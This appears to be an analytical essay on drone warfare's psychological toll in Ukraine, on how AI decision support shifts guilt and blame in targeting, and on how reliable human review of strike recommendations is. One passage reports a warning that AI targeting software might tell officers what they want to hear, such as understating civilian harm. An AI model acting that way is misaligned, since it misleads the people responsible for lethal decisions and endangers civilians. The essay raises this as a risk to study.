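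Leaving the military was traumatic for most of the veterans, in some cases because they felt guilty towards comrades who were still fighting. Some regarded themselves as soldiers on pause and expected to go back. Others identified as veterans and stayed involved in veterans' affairs. Still others wanted to be civilians again, including a university student who preferred not to reveal that he had served. Some rested for months before resuming an active life, while others went straight back to work, mostly because their families depended on them.

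On a World Health Organization questionnaire, 11% of participants rated their quality of life as high, 57% as above average and 32% as average. Nobody rated it lower. (No split of 39 people gives these percentages, but four, 21 and 12 people out of 37 would.)

None of the participants named a problem that only drone operators have. The researchers conclude that operators return to civilian life much as other veterans do, except that they have a skill they may be able to use at work. This is plausible, but the team interviewed no infantry or artillery veterans for comparison.

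### Pilots who say they sleep well

The Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) gives a more positive account. The newspaper interviewed nine top pilots in May 2026 at a competition organised by the Ukrainian armed forces. It asked how they felt about the Russian soldiers they had watched themselves kill or maim, and how they slept. All nine said they slept fine. One estimated that his drones had hit more than 500 Russian soldiers, and admitted to "some pleasure" in scoring hits.

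The competitors were mostly experienced pilots from front-line units and instructors with years of combat flying. A pilot who had quit because of nightmares would not have been there. Even without this selection, nine people are too few to show that the problem is rare. If 20% of all pilots slept badly, there would still be about a 13% chance that nine chosen at random all slept well.

The pilots could speak fairly freely because no commanders were present and the newspaper withheld their names. But the newspaper asked about killing and sleep in a single question, so a pilot who admitted to sleeping badly might have seemed to be confessing remorse.

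Many of the pilots also believe that they are fighting a just war of defence. Several told the Kyiv Post that any Russian soldier who enters Ukraine is a legitimate target. One had flown about 100 km from his home town, which his family had been forced to leave. Another disliked killing but thought of each attack as protecting his comrades. The veterans in the Veteran Hub study gave similar reasons. American Reaper crews, by contrast, could not say they were defending their home towns. A pilot convinced that killing is necessary should be at less risk of moral injury.

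Belief in the cause offers little protection against exhaustion, grief or the fear of being the next casualty, and that belief may weaken after the war. Researchers could test how much it helps by comparing volunteers with conscripts, or Ukrainian pilots with Russian pilots who do the same work.

Pavlo, a 30-year-old FPV pilot who returned to Kyiv after more than a year at the front, isn't doing as well as the nine competitors. He told the BBC that he panics at the sound of bees and flies because they remind him of the drones that hunted him and his unit.

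### Listening for drones

A shell is audible for only a few seconds, but according to a soldier with the callsign Savur, who lost an arm in an FPV attack, a drone can hover within earshot for hours. He could not know whether its pilot had seen him, was looking for someone else or was about to attack. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Drones and the psyche* adds that soldiers used to expect danger from fairly predictable directions, while a drone can come from anywhere and often stays out of sight.

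Sound is often the only warning of a drone attack. A drone must fly low to drop a small munition accurately, so a louder or higher-pitched buzz may mean that an attack has begun. Ukrainian clinicians report that many soldiers avoid wearing headsets for fear of missing the sound. Soldiers also look up constantly, which makes them more likely to step on a mine.

Soldiers get little relief even when they can't hear drones. Serhii Andriichenko, chief psychiatrist at Kyiv's military hospital, told the BBC that soldiers moving up to their positions are constantly afraid and listen carefully for drones. Psychologists call fear of something that hasn't happened yet anticipatory anxiety.

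*Drones Having Psychological Impact on Soldiers* cites a psychiatrist with the US 25th Infantry Division who noticed during the Vietnam War that psychiatric referrals and complaints rose while the soldiers' deployment was uncertain and fell once it was definite. If uncertainty was the cause, drones should be especially stressful because they create it all day. But some soldiers may have sought a referral in the hope of staying at home, and stopped trying once the decision was final.

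Drone crews can exploit this anxiety. Bokhii said his unit would keep drones buzzing above a Russian soldier in a strong shelter until he could no longer bear it and ran into the open, where he was easier to hit. Even fairly slow FPV drones can overtake a running man.

### Blocked evacuation and rotation

Drones can also stop help from reaching the wounded. Clinicians have described the case of a 28-year-old Ukrainian soldier, with some details changed to protect his identity. Munitions from a drone left him unable to move his legs. His comrades put on tourniquets but had to take cover because reconnaissance drones were still overhead. One drone attacked him five more times while another filmed him. When his comrades tried again to move him, a drone spotted them and dropped more munitions. He got out after 14 hours, in the dark, and later had both legs amputated. While recovering, he went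 on social media and watched the video of the attack, which people had liked and commented on.

Mihaylo Sahadiak, a soldier interviewed in *Haunted by the hum of drones* (Videmšek, 2026), was near Kramatorsk when his group found a badly wounded man and called for a robotic stretcher, a remote-controlled vehicle with a bed. A few minutes after they loaded him onto it, a drone killed him and wounded two others. The next time a stretcher came, drones attacked again and wounded Sahadiak. A soldier who has seen this happen has reason to fear even a minor wound.

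Replacing a crew also means moving people in the open. Veterans told Skorokhod and colleagues that crews used to go out in the morning and return in the evening, but now stay at their positions for longer to reduce the risk of being hit on the way. One operator spent only 21 days away from his positions in nine months, 14 of them in hospital. His case was exceptional. The researchers attribute such long stays to the fighting, staff shortages, weather and the need for continuous flights.

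Doctors have long treated battle stress with rest close to the front. Drones now threaten soldiers up to 40 km from the front in Ukraine, according to the BBC, so a soldier may have to travel much further to feel safe.

Often only those in the same trench can help a soldier. The Military Health System's *Beyond the battlefield* describes iCOVER, a method that American and Israeli military researchers developed for soldiers who freeze under stress. A teammate tells the soldier what has happened, what is happening and what will happen next, then asks the soldier to do one simple thing. The article gives no results from using iCOVER in drone warfare.

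### Symptoms away from the front

Back in Kyiv, Pavlo reacts to the sound of lawnmowers, motorcycles and air conditioners. He explained that he can quickly check something he sees, but feels he must respond to an unknown sound. Taking cover from every buzz takes little effort at the front and may save a soldier's life, but the same habit makes ordinary life exhausting at home, where almost every buzz is a false alarm.

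Other soldiers suddenly switch off the lights or hide under furniture. Andriichenko said patients often don't remember what set them off, and only learn from a relative that someone had turned on a fan. Sahadiak heard drones constantly during his first weeks in hospital and often thought he saw one coming. He told Videmšek that this had improved a little, but he still needed painkillers to sleep.

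Civilians near the front develop similar habits. Dmytro Olifirenko, a border guard in Kherson, was waiting at a bus stop when a drone dropped a munition on the stop and wounded him in the head, face and leg. He now hears drones whether or not they are there, and keeps listening for them when he travels to another city. Human Rights Watch, cited by the BBC, found that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians in Kherson with FPV drones.

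Further from the front, people mostly fear Shahed drones, which are the size of a small car and can fly hundreds of miles. New Lines' *How the Sound of Drones Inflicts Psychological Trauma in Ukraine*, based on interviews with more than 40 civilians, shows that the sound troubles people outside the armed forces too, but not how many. Surveys of the war's general effects don't measure this either. In a study cited by The Hospitalist, 35% of parents of Ukrainian children reported increased anxiety, but missiles, displacement or an absent father could have caused it as easily as drones.

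To be diagnosed with PTSD under the World Health Organization's current manual, a person must have a sense of current threat. In Ukraine the threat is often real, so someone who keeps away from windows in a city that drones still attack isn't necessarily ill. Clinicians have to judge whether the person's fear exceeds the danger.

### Patients are not the army

At an American military conference in August 2025, Oleh Berezyuk, who directs psychological rehabilitation at a hospital in Lviv, spoke about the effects of drone warfare on soldiers and civilians. He said that 70% of patients reported signs of burnout, 38% had PTSD and 11% had suicidal thoughts. The Military Health System report of his talk omits the number of patients, the period covered and how staff assessed them. It also doesn't explain how the hospital separated the effects of drones from those of other weapons.

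These percentages describe people who had reached a hospital. Suppose 100 of 1,000 soldiers have PTSD. If 30 of them and 50 of the other 900 become patients, 38% of the patients will have PTSD, nearly four times the rate in the whole force.

*Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD in a Medical‐Rehabilitation Sample* (Hyland, Shevlin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about patients. Between November 2023 and May 2024, psychiatrists and psychologists interviewed 590 soldiers in Ukrainian hospitals and rehabilitation centres. They diagnosed PTSD in 45.9% and complex PTSD, which adds lasting problems with emotions, self-worth and relationships, in another 21.5%. However, a high rate is unsurprising because 349 of the soldiers (59%) were there mainly for intense stress reactions.

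The rate also varied widely by setting. All 125 rehabilitation patients had one of the two diagnoses, compared with 273 of the 465 patients in general hospitals (59%). Hyland and colleagues warn that their sample doesn't represent the armed forces, and they knew of no estimate that does. They still infer that hundreds of thousands of soldiers and veterans probably have serious post-traumatic distress. That doesn't follow from a sample of patients, though it may be true in a country where millions have served. They also didn't report how many of the traumatic events involved drones.

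Videmšek presents the same percentages as if they described soldiers who had spent a long time on the battlefield. He also reports a much lower forecast from veterans' associations and aid organisations, which expect between a tenth and a quarter of veterans to develop PTSD or other serious mental health problems.

The Ukrainian Ground Forces say that more than 70% of soldiers' consultations with military psychologists concern fatigue and daily problems rather than deep trauma, according to Euromaidan Press' *Sleep loss, family worries, paperwork*. This is the army's own figure, and some soldiers who complain of poor sleep may have nightmares they don't mention. It still suggests that the problems seen in hospital patients are not typical of most soldiers.

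### Is "FPV syndrome" a new condition?

Moisieiev calls constant anxiety under round-the-clock surveillance "FPV syndrome" and compares it with shell shock in the First World War. He heads a company that makes electronic-warfare equipment, and he presents no patients or data. Others use different names for much the same thing. Andriichenko describes "droneophobia" in his patients, the NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence calls "Drone Anxiety" an informal term among analysts, and New Lines reports "drone-induced anxiety" among civilians.

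Videmšek goes further and writes that experts see a new subtype of PTSD. The expert he quotes on the effects of drones, the American psychologist Joseph Bonvie, compares drones to flying roadside bombs and thinks the feeling of being watched keeps soldiers in a state of alarm. Soldiers could feel this way without having a new disorder. Bonvie also appears to have published with Andriichenko, so they are not independent sources.

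To count as a distinct condition, FPV syndrome would need symptoms, a course or a response to treatment that existing diagnoses don't explain. The reported symptoms include nightmares, constant watchfulness, avoidance and panic at a particular sound, all of which doctors already recognise in PTSD, acute stress reactions or phobias. The trigger is new, and so are some of the habits, such as scanning the sky on a walk with one's children.

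The soldier who waited 14 hours for evacuation offers a little evidence on treatment. He met the criteria for PTSD and, five months after the attack, entered a specialised centre, where he received medication, standard trauma therapies, sport and much else. When he left, he no longer had PTSD, but he was still markedly afraid of drones, especially in the early morning. This fear could equally have been a separate condition, a remnant of his PTSD, or a reasonable fear in a country under attack, and a single case can't show which.

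A stronger test would compare soldiers who had mainly faced drones with soldiers who had been in similar danger but had mainly faced artillery. If the two groups differed only in which sounds frightened them, a separate diagnosis would add little. For now, "FPV syndrome" is best understood as a label for known reactions to a new weapon.

Such a label can still be useful if it reminds a doctor to ask about fans and lawnmowers. But naming a condition after a weapon can also mislead doctors about its cause, as happened with shell shock. A doctor who attributes every symptom to drones may overlook a soldier's grief or exhaustion.

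### If drones find their own targets

Some FPV drones already steer themselves on the final approach after a pilot has chosen the target. If drones also begin to find targets by themselves, their crews may be safer, because a drone that needs no control signal doesn't reveal its pilot's position. Crews may also see fewer deaths, though they would not necessarily feel less guilt. Operators who watch over their own infantry would still see comrades die, and they could also worry about being unable to call a drone back.

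Soldiers on the ground would lose some protection against drones that can operate without a radio link. Jamming wouldn't stop these drones, and a detector that picks up control signals would give no warning, so soldiers would rely even more on hearing them. There could also be more drones in the air, since their number would no longer depend on how many pilots were available. All this could make the waiting worse. If the software were poor at finding people under trees, some places might become safer, but soldiers would have trouble knowing which.

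It is less clear whether an autonomous drone would be more frightening than an equally dangerous piloted one. Sahadiak felt the Russian pilots were toying with his group, which he called pure sadism. A machine can't enjoy cruelty, so its attacks might feel less personal. But a soldier facing a human pilot can hope to surrender or be spared.

The clinical evidence from Ukraine described here doesn't compare piloted drones with automated ones. The patients in the Lviv and Hyland figures had been exposed to war in general, and the soldiers who described individual attacks mostly described drones they believed someone was flying. Moisieiev expects artificial intelligence to remove people from the control loop and make matters worse, but he offers no evidence about fear.

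Soldiers on the ground often can't tell whether a drone has a pilot, so any difference in fear between piloted and autonomous drones would depend partly on what they believe. Researchers could study this in training by flying identical drones over two groups of soldiers, telling one group that a pilot was in control and the other that software was choosing the targets. They could then measure stress and how often soldiers left good cover. An exercise couldn't reproduce the fear of death, but it could separate the effect of believing that software is choosing the targets from the effect of the drone itself.

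## Guilt and blame when a machine shares the decision

Software that helps choose a target may change how the person who approves the strike feels about the deaths. That person may feel less guilty because the software did much of the choosing. They may also feel more burdened because they must still answer for a choice they had little chance to check. The same officer could experience both, feeling little guilt for a year and then feeling the burden when an inquiry begins.

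### Why automation might relieve guilt

One argument is that people suffer after a killing because they feel they caused it, and that automation weakens this feeling, so people who kill with its help should suffer less.

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) used the term "moral buffer" for a machine or interface that stands between a person and the effect of their act, making them feel less responsible for it. One of her examples is APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who switches off life support on its advice can think that the computer made the decision. She also criticised a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it made planning an attack feel less serious.

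Cummings makes an argument but doesn't test it. Her best-known evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% refused when they couldn't. These results suggest that distance makes people more willing to do harm. They don't show that people feel better about it afterwards, and the experiments didn't test the effect of automation.

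Distress comes only partly from feeling that one caused a death. Among US drone crews, feeling responsible for a bystander's death was associated with PTSD symptoms, but analysts who fired no weapons were also unusually distressed, and Ukrainian operators found it hardest to watch their own side's soldiers die. Sharing the decision with a machine can do little to relieve grief, exhaustion or helplessness.

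### Measuring the sense of agency

Researchers have tested whether orders or automation weaken people's sense of agency, the feeling that they cause what they do. People's own reports of this feeling are unreliable because they tend to describe themselves favourably, so researchers often measure it through time perception. When people choose to press a key and a tone follows, they judge the delay between the two to be shorter than when the movement is involuntary. A shorter estimate therefore suggests a stronger sense of agency.

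*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) used this measure to study obedience. Participants could give another volunteer a painful electric shock in exchange for money. In some trials they chose freely, and in others the experimenter told them what to do. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay. The 39 civilian students gave estimates about 0.27 standard deviations longer under orders than when they chose freely, which suggests that orders weakened their sense of agency. The 38 junior cadets showed no clear difference.

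In a second experiment, orders lengthened the estimates of 30 senior cadets by about 0.21 standard deviations but had no clear effect on 28 junior cadets or 27 privates. Caspar and colleagues conclude that life as a subordinate reduces the sense of agency even in free choices, and that officer training may restore it. The conclusion about training is tentative because they compared different people instead of following the same cadets through training. The conclusion about subordinates is also uncertain because they measured each estimate against that person's own average, which shows how much orders changed the sense of agency but not much about how strong it was to begin with.

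Automation may have a similar effect. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2012 flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which people's sense of agency fell as automation increased. In another experiment it cites, people who pointed and clicked with a computer's help kept their sense of control up to a certain level of assistance. Limited help from a computer may therefore do little to weaken a person's sense of having acted.

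The same team later asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators deciding whether to attack (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*). In the morally difficult trials, an attack could kill enemies but also harm civilians, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants made some decisions with AI advice and some without, and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

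Their ratings averaged 75.22 without AI and 69.11 with it. Having only 4 seconds lowered the average from 73.26 to 70.82. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. A person who gives a 69 on this scale still feels largely responsible.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a related experiment in which cadets received advice from either an aggressive AI or a cautious one. Both AIs influenced decisions in the morally difficult trials, and both lowered the responsibility cadets said they felt. But the implicit measure of agency rose in the difficult trials, which most resemble the decisions likely to trouble someone later.

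The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* tested a similar task in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Military cadets and officers again felt less responsible with AI, but their sense of responsibility appeared to recover when the AI made a mistake. This complicates the argument that sharing a decision with AI relieves operators, because they most need relief after a strike on the wrong people, and that may be when AI no longer makes them feel less responsible.

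These experiments support the claim that automation weakens felt responsibility, at least slightly. They did not test whether this leads to less distress, because participants only rated their responsibility moments after a simulated attack, and nobody measured their distress over the long term.

### Why automation might add to the burden

The opposing argument is that automation makes the job worse, because blame is hard to bear for something you couldn't control. The rule is that a human who approves an attack must answer for it, so a person who can't check the software's recommendation carries the blame for errors they had no way to catch.

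The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. The Army board that recommended reprimanding a Patriot tactical director in 2003 arguably treated him this way, since the Army had chosen the software's settings and trained the crews to trust it.

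Many philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create what others call a responsibility gap. The programmers can't foresee a particular attack, the commander can't control it, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. *Moral zombies* also argues that algorithms are not moral agents. Elish is concerned with who gets the blame and Sparrow with who deserves it, so both can be right about the same strike. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an armed force may find it easier to blame the person who pressed the button.

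Sparrow's argument applies less clearly to a decision-support system, because a person has accepted the recommendation. But on the usual philosophical account, that person is morally responsible only if they also understood the situation well enough.

Even someone who relies on software exactly as much as they should can be troubled by being unable to check whether it was right. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, and an analyst who can't improve on it approves 40 recommendations a day for 50 days. About 100 of those 2,000 approvals will be wrong. The analyst knows this but may never learn which ones. Some people would find comfort in not knowing, while others would suspect every strike they had approved.

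### Whom the public blames

The burdening argument depends on other people blaming the operator. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, tested whether they do in three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. They varied the machine's autonomy and found that the more autonomous it was, the less people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People's trust in the system's reliability hardly depended on its autonomy.

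This finding counts against the strongest version of Elish's claim, in which the public blames the nearest human however little that person controlled. It is less reassuring for an analyst who approves a machine's recommendations, because the analyst still makes the formal decision. The machine's autonomy is therefore low, and the public has more reason to blame the human. Blame can also fall and still be substantial, and survey respondents have less at stake than a bereaved father or a general defending an expensive programme.

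People still seem to assign blame when a machine is involved in a decision. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, participants assigned moral responsibility to AI systems, although philosophers have objected to doing so. They also held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. If the public still wants someone to answer for a death, only the human partner can, because a robot can't apologise, resign or go to prison.

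Following a machine's advice may also excuse a person less than following a colleague's. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) found that observers held people more responsible for acting selfishly when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's. But observers punished both groups equally, and the experiment concerned selfish choices, not killing.

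### Feeling responsible without control

Operators' own feelings may depend more on how much choice they appear to have than on how much control they really have. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. When the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those offered. The screen listed six actions, but for some participants software had disabled two, four or five as unsafe.

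Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, and the number of choices made no significant difference among the rest. Those with a choice felt more responsible even though they had no control over the crash in the last video, where every action led to one. Some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they had caused, because participants with a choice had made more mistakes in the first nine videos.

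A targeting officer who can only approve or reject one proposed strike has much the same choice as the participants who had a single action, so this evidence suggests the officer should feel some relief. But participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions, and doing so did nothing to save the drone. Rejecting a strike can save a family, which makes it much harder for the officer to believe afterwards that there was no real choice.

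### A family killed by mistake

Suppose software marks a house as a rocket store because lorries from a known depot have stopped there on four nights and a militant's phone has been active nearby. The recommendation is reasonable on the data shown, and an analyst approves the strike. But the lorries were delivering flour, and the strike kills a family of five.

If the analyst had 20 seconds, as some Israeli officers reportedly did, there was time to read the summary but not to watch the video. The analyst helped cause the deaths but had little chance to understand the situation, so most of the blame should go to whoever set the pace. But an analyst who knew that the software often mistook food deliveries for arms shipments would share the blame, even with 20 seconds. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* argues similarly that pilots aren't to blame when an autopilot malfunctions,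 but may be if they handed over control in a situation where they knew it made errors. Afterward, some analysts would tell themselves that nobody could have done better, and others would be ashamed of having agreed to work that way.

Legal responsibility is harder to assign. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an analyst who made an honest mistake about the house would probably not be a criminal. The state may still be responsible for an unlawful attack if its commanders could have allowed more time. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that the main legal difficulty with systems such as Lavender comes more from their use than their design, because they produce targets so quickly and in such numbers that it is harder to comply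 with the law.

If the analyst had an hour, blame depends largely on how they used it. An analyst who watched the video, asked for a second opinion and found nothing suspicious deserves little blame. They could still feel guiltier than one who had 20 seconds, because an hour allows more decisions to regret, such as not asking for another night of surveillance. An analyst who never opened the video, which showed children's bicycles by the door, was negligent. That could justify military discipline or, under some national laws, prosecution, though it would not normally amount to a war crime.

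Now suppose the software advised waiting, and the analyst ordered the strike anyway. The analyst can't cite a recommendation to strike, and a prosecutor could use the record of the warning to argue that the analyst knew the house might be a home. But the analyst may have had a credible report that the software lacked, in which case overruling it could have been just as reasonable as following it was in the other versions. The same number of people died, and the decision may have been equally careful, but an analyst who overruled the software will have far more trouble defending the decision.

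An analyst who expects more blame for wrongly rejecting the software's recommendation than for wrongly approving it has a selfish reason to agree with the software. Suppose the software identifies a house as a rocket store and recommends a strike. Approving a strike on a home would bring the analyst one unit of blame, and rejecting a strike on a real rocket store would bring three. If the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the house is a home, the expected blame is 0.7 units for approving and 0.9 for rejecting. Rejecting carries less expected blame only when that chance exceeds 75%. This analyst doesn't trust the software too much, so training against automation bias wouldn't help. The armed force would have to change how it treats people who reject a recommendation and turn out to be wrong.

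### How relief could weaken checking

Expecting to feel guilty gives people a reason to be careful. Dobos and colleagues describe the worry that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care to prevent mistakes. If so, the relief from guilt that protects an officer's mental health would put more civilians in danger. It could also leave officers with more guilt in the end, since less checking means more mistaken strikes.

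Some evidence supports this worry. Cummings reports a flight-simulator experiment from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. Making people less accountable would plausibly have the opposite effect.

Experiments with money support the same conclusion. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave significantly less to the other person. Those with the strongest concern for others were more likely to involve it, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, who behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. The people in these experiments gained something by behaving badly, but a targeting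 officer who kills the wrong person usually only saves time and effort, so the temptation is to be careless rather than selfish.

*Split-Second Decisions* is evidence against a simple link between feeling less responsible and checking less. AI advice made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable suggestions, and it made them feel less responsible. Time pressure made them feel even less responsible, but it did not make them follow more bad advice. Feeling less responsible may therefore accompany over-reliance without causing it.

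To restore responsibility, Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people in groups tend to leave the work to one another. That may make each person more careful, but it also leaves one person alone with the consequences when a strike goes wrong. It would be fairer to require the officer to explain how they checked the target, and to judge them on that rather than on the outcome.

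### Autonomous weapons and the soldier's role

With an autonomous weapon, a person decides earlier and in more general terms. A soldier might set a weapon at dawn to attack tanks in a valley for six hours, and at noon it might destroy a tractor and kill the driver. The soldier never saw the tractor or pulled a trigger, so has no memory of either to relive. But the soldier chose the valley and the six hours, and may feel guilty about setting limits that were too wide.

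Such weapons could also change how soldiers see their own purpose. *Human-Machine Integration and Service Member Well-being* (2024), a review by the Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness that the US Army requested, reports the ethicist Jai Galliott's argument that people need to set goals and reach them by their own efforts. He argues that those who only supervise machines may lose their sense of agency and purpose. Some Ukrainian operators who never flew strike missions regretted it, which gives his argument some support. Others might be glad to leave the killing to a machine.

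The effect on morale may depend on whose side the machine is on. *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* compares autonomous weapons with earlier inventions. In 1916, the first tanks reassured the Canadian infantry beside them and frightened the enemy, while British sailors suffered under the constant threat of unseen submarines. The article concludes that morale depends less on the technology than on how armed forces introduce it and what people say about it. This is plausible, but the article relies mostly on historical parallels and includes little testimony from soldiers. Tanks also differ from autonomous weapons in that they carried crews who shared the infantry's danger.

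Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when ground forces were under fire. Others disputed the finding. The institute itself says US troops will work with AI under certain technical and operational conditions and with suitable oversight. Soldiers who hold that view may not feel replaced by a machine as long as someone they trust remains in charge of it.

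### The missing evidence on mental health

Almost nothing is known about the mental health of people who approve algorithmic recommendations. The Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness looked for research on the psychological effects of working with military machines and found little. Drone operator was the only comparable job for which it found studies of mental health risks. Those studies are a poor guide to targeting staff, because drone crews usually watch the people they kill, while an officer in a targeting cell may see only a name and a score.

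First-hand accounts are rare and mostly anonymous. An Israeli intelligence officer who had used Lavender, quoted by the Guardian in April 2024, said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The machine "did it coldly", the officer said, and that made it easier. Another said he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. The first remark fits the relieving argument, and the second resembles the loss of purpose that Galliott describes. Both officers spoke within months of the strikes, while the war was still going on, so their remarks don't show how they would feel once it was over.

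## How reliable human approval of strikes is

An officer who approves strikes without exercising judgment protects nobody. Armed forces maintain that their officers do much more than sign off. When the Pentagon announced new AI tools for targeting in June 2026, its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

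The argument for human approval is that software makes mistakes, but a trained person looks at each recommendation before anyone fires and rejects the bad ones, so few wrong strikes go ahead. This works only if the reviewer has information that doesn't come from the machine, time to use it, the skill to spot an error and the freedom to refuse. The reviewer must also refuse wrong recommendations more readily than right ones. (Approval can also make someone answerable for an attack, and it may do that even if it never stops an error.)

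### What the reviewer has to work with

*Independent information.* An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a fictional case. At 2.47 a.m., an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff have spent 16 hours recording the pattern of activity there, and the Australian commander, who has never met them, has 90 seconds to decide. The commander asks those staff a question by radio, then approves the strike. Such a question may show whether they still trust their work, but it is unlikely to reveal a mistake they share with the software.

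The system that proposes a target may also estimate the civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that software built on advanced AI models might give officers the answers they want, for example by understating collateral damage. They add that an enemy could feed it false sensor data. Researchers have seen these kinds of failure in experiments with such models, but the experiments don't show that fielded targeting systems have them. Even a careful commander can make the wrong decision if told to expect three civilian deaths when the true figure is 12.

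Reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, and 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, at ten minutes each. At a moderate pace of 50 recommendations a day, two people could spend ten minutes on each one. But at the thousand decisions an hour that some US Army leaders hope for, ten-minute reviews would require 167 people working at once.

The time available for review often depends on the target, and hiring more reviewers won't help if a vehicle is about to drive away. A few extra seconds may not help much either, since time pressure didn't make cadets and officers follow more bad advice in the *Split-Second Decisions* experiment. But that result is weak evidence about the difference between 20 seconds and ten minutes, because ten minutes is long enough to open the video or ring another unit.

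The West Point cadets had a guide to the shapes of the aircraft, but an officer judging whether a pattern of phone calls belongs to a militant has no such guide and may never learn whether the judgment was right. An armed force that doesn't collect that information can't know how skilled its reviewers are.

The Cove's article ends by appealing to officers' courage and integrity and reminding them that they can say no. But a safeguard that depends on officers' courage every time will sometimes fail. Commanders can also take away much of this freedom by ordering officers to accept a system's output, as Israeli officers said happened with Lavender.

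### How many wrong strikes get through

If software makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the reviewer approves each wrong one with probability *f*, the reviewer will approve *N* × *e* × *f* wrong strikes on average. With 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, that is 8 wrong strikes if *f* is 8%, 18 if it is 18%, and 58 if it is 58%.

These three rates come from different laboratory tasks, and none is an estimate for a real targeting cell. Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would switch to wrong advice about aircraft 8% of the time, and young civilians 18% of the time. Students in the drone task deferred to the robot 58% of the time, but that figure includes cases where the robot was right. The difference between 8% and 58% therefore can't be used to estimate how many lives better training would save.

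The rates also understate how often reviewers would approve a wrong strike, because they count only people who changed their minds. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake alone will approve the strike too. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice (77%), about 23 of every 100 wrong recommendations would match an error the cadet had already made. Adding the eight switches gives 31 wrong answers. The same calculation gives about 66 for the young civilians, who were right only 52% of the time in practice, and about 66 for the drone students, after allowing for their switching somewhat less often when they had been right.

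These figures are rough, since people may have done worse under time pressure than in practice. But they suggest that when the machine's advice was wrong in the aircraft task, poor judgement led to more errors than deference to the machine did. Without automation bias, the cadets would still have made about three quarters of those errors.

A reviewer who refused every recommendation would stop every wrong strike, so a reviewer's record also has to include the right recommendations they refuse. If *r* is the probability of refusing a right recommendation, the number of right recommendations refused is *N* × (1 − *e*) × *r*. The West Point experiment can't be used to estimate *r*, because its 44% figure for algorithm aversion seems to include cadets who already agreed with the advice. The values of *r* in this table are invented.

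| Reviewer of 1,000 recommendations | Wrong ones approved, of 100 | Right ones refused, of 900 | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Refuses 30% at random | 70 | 270 | 10% |
| Trusting (*f* = 58%, *r* = 2%) | 58 | 18 | 6.2% |
| Selective (*f* = 18%, *r* = 10%) | 18 | 90 | 2.2% |
| Suspicious (*f* = 8%, *r* = 45%) | 8 | 405 | 1.6% |

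A reviewer who refuses 300 recommendations at random does not make the remaining strikes any more accurate, though the number of refusals might make the reviewer look strict. The force could have got the same result by deleting 300 recommendations unread.

The suspicious reviewer approves ten fewer wrong strikes than the selective one but refuses 315 more right ones. Which reviewer is better depends on the targets. Refusing to strike an ammunition store does little harm if the store will still be there next week, but a rocket launcher that an officer refuses to strike may fire that night.

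When the software is more accurate, the reviewer refuses more right recommendations for each wrong one stopped. If only ten of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the selective reviewer stops about eight of them and refuses 99 right ones. Review then does more good than harm only if carrying out a wrong strike is at least 12 times as bad as refusing a right one. This gives some support to Kahn's point that adding a human doesn't always add safety. Still, many people would accept that ratio if the wrong strike kills a family and officers can resubmit a refused target with better evidence.

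### More targets, even lawful ones

In Shereshevsky's illustration, people using traditional methods might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, whereas an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If a tenth of the proposals were wrong in both cases, reviewers approved 18% of the wrong ones, and the force attacked everything they approved, wrong strikes would rise from about two a year to about 330.

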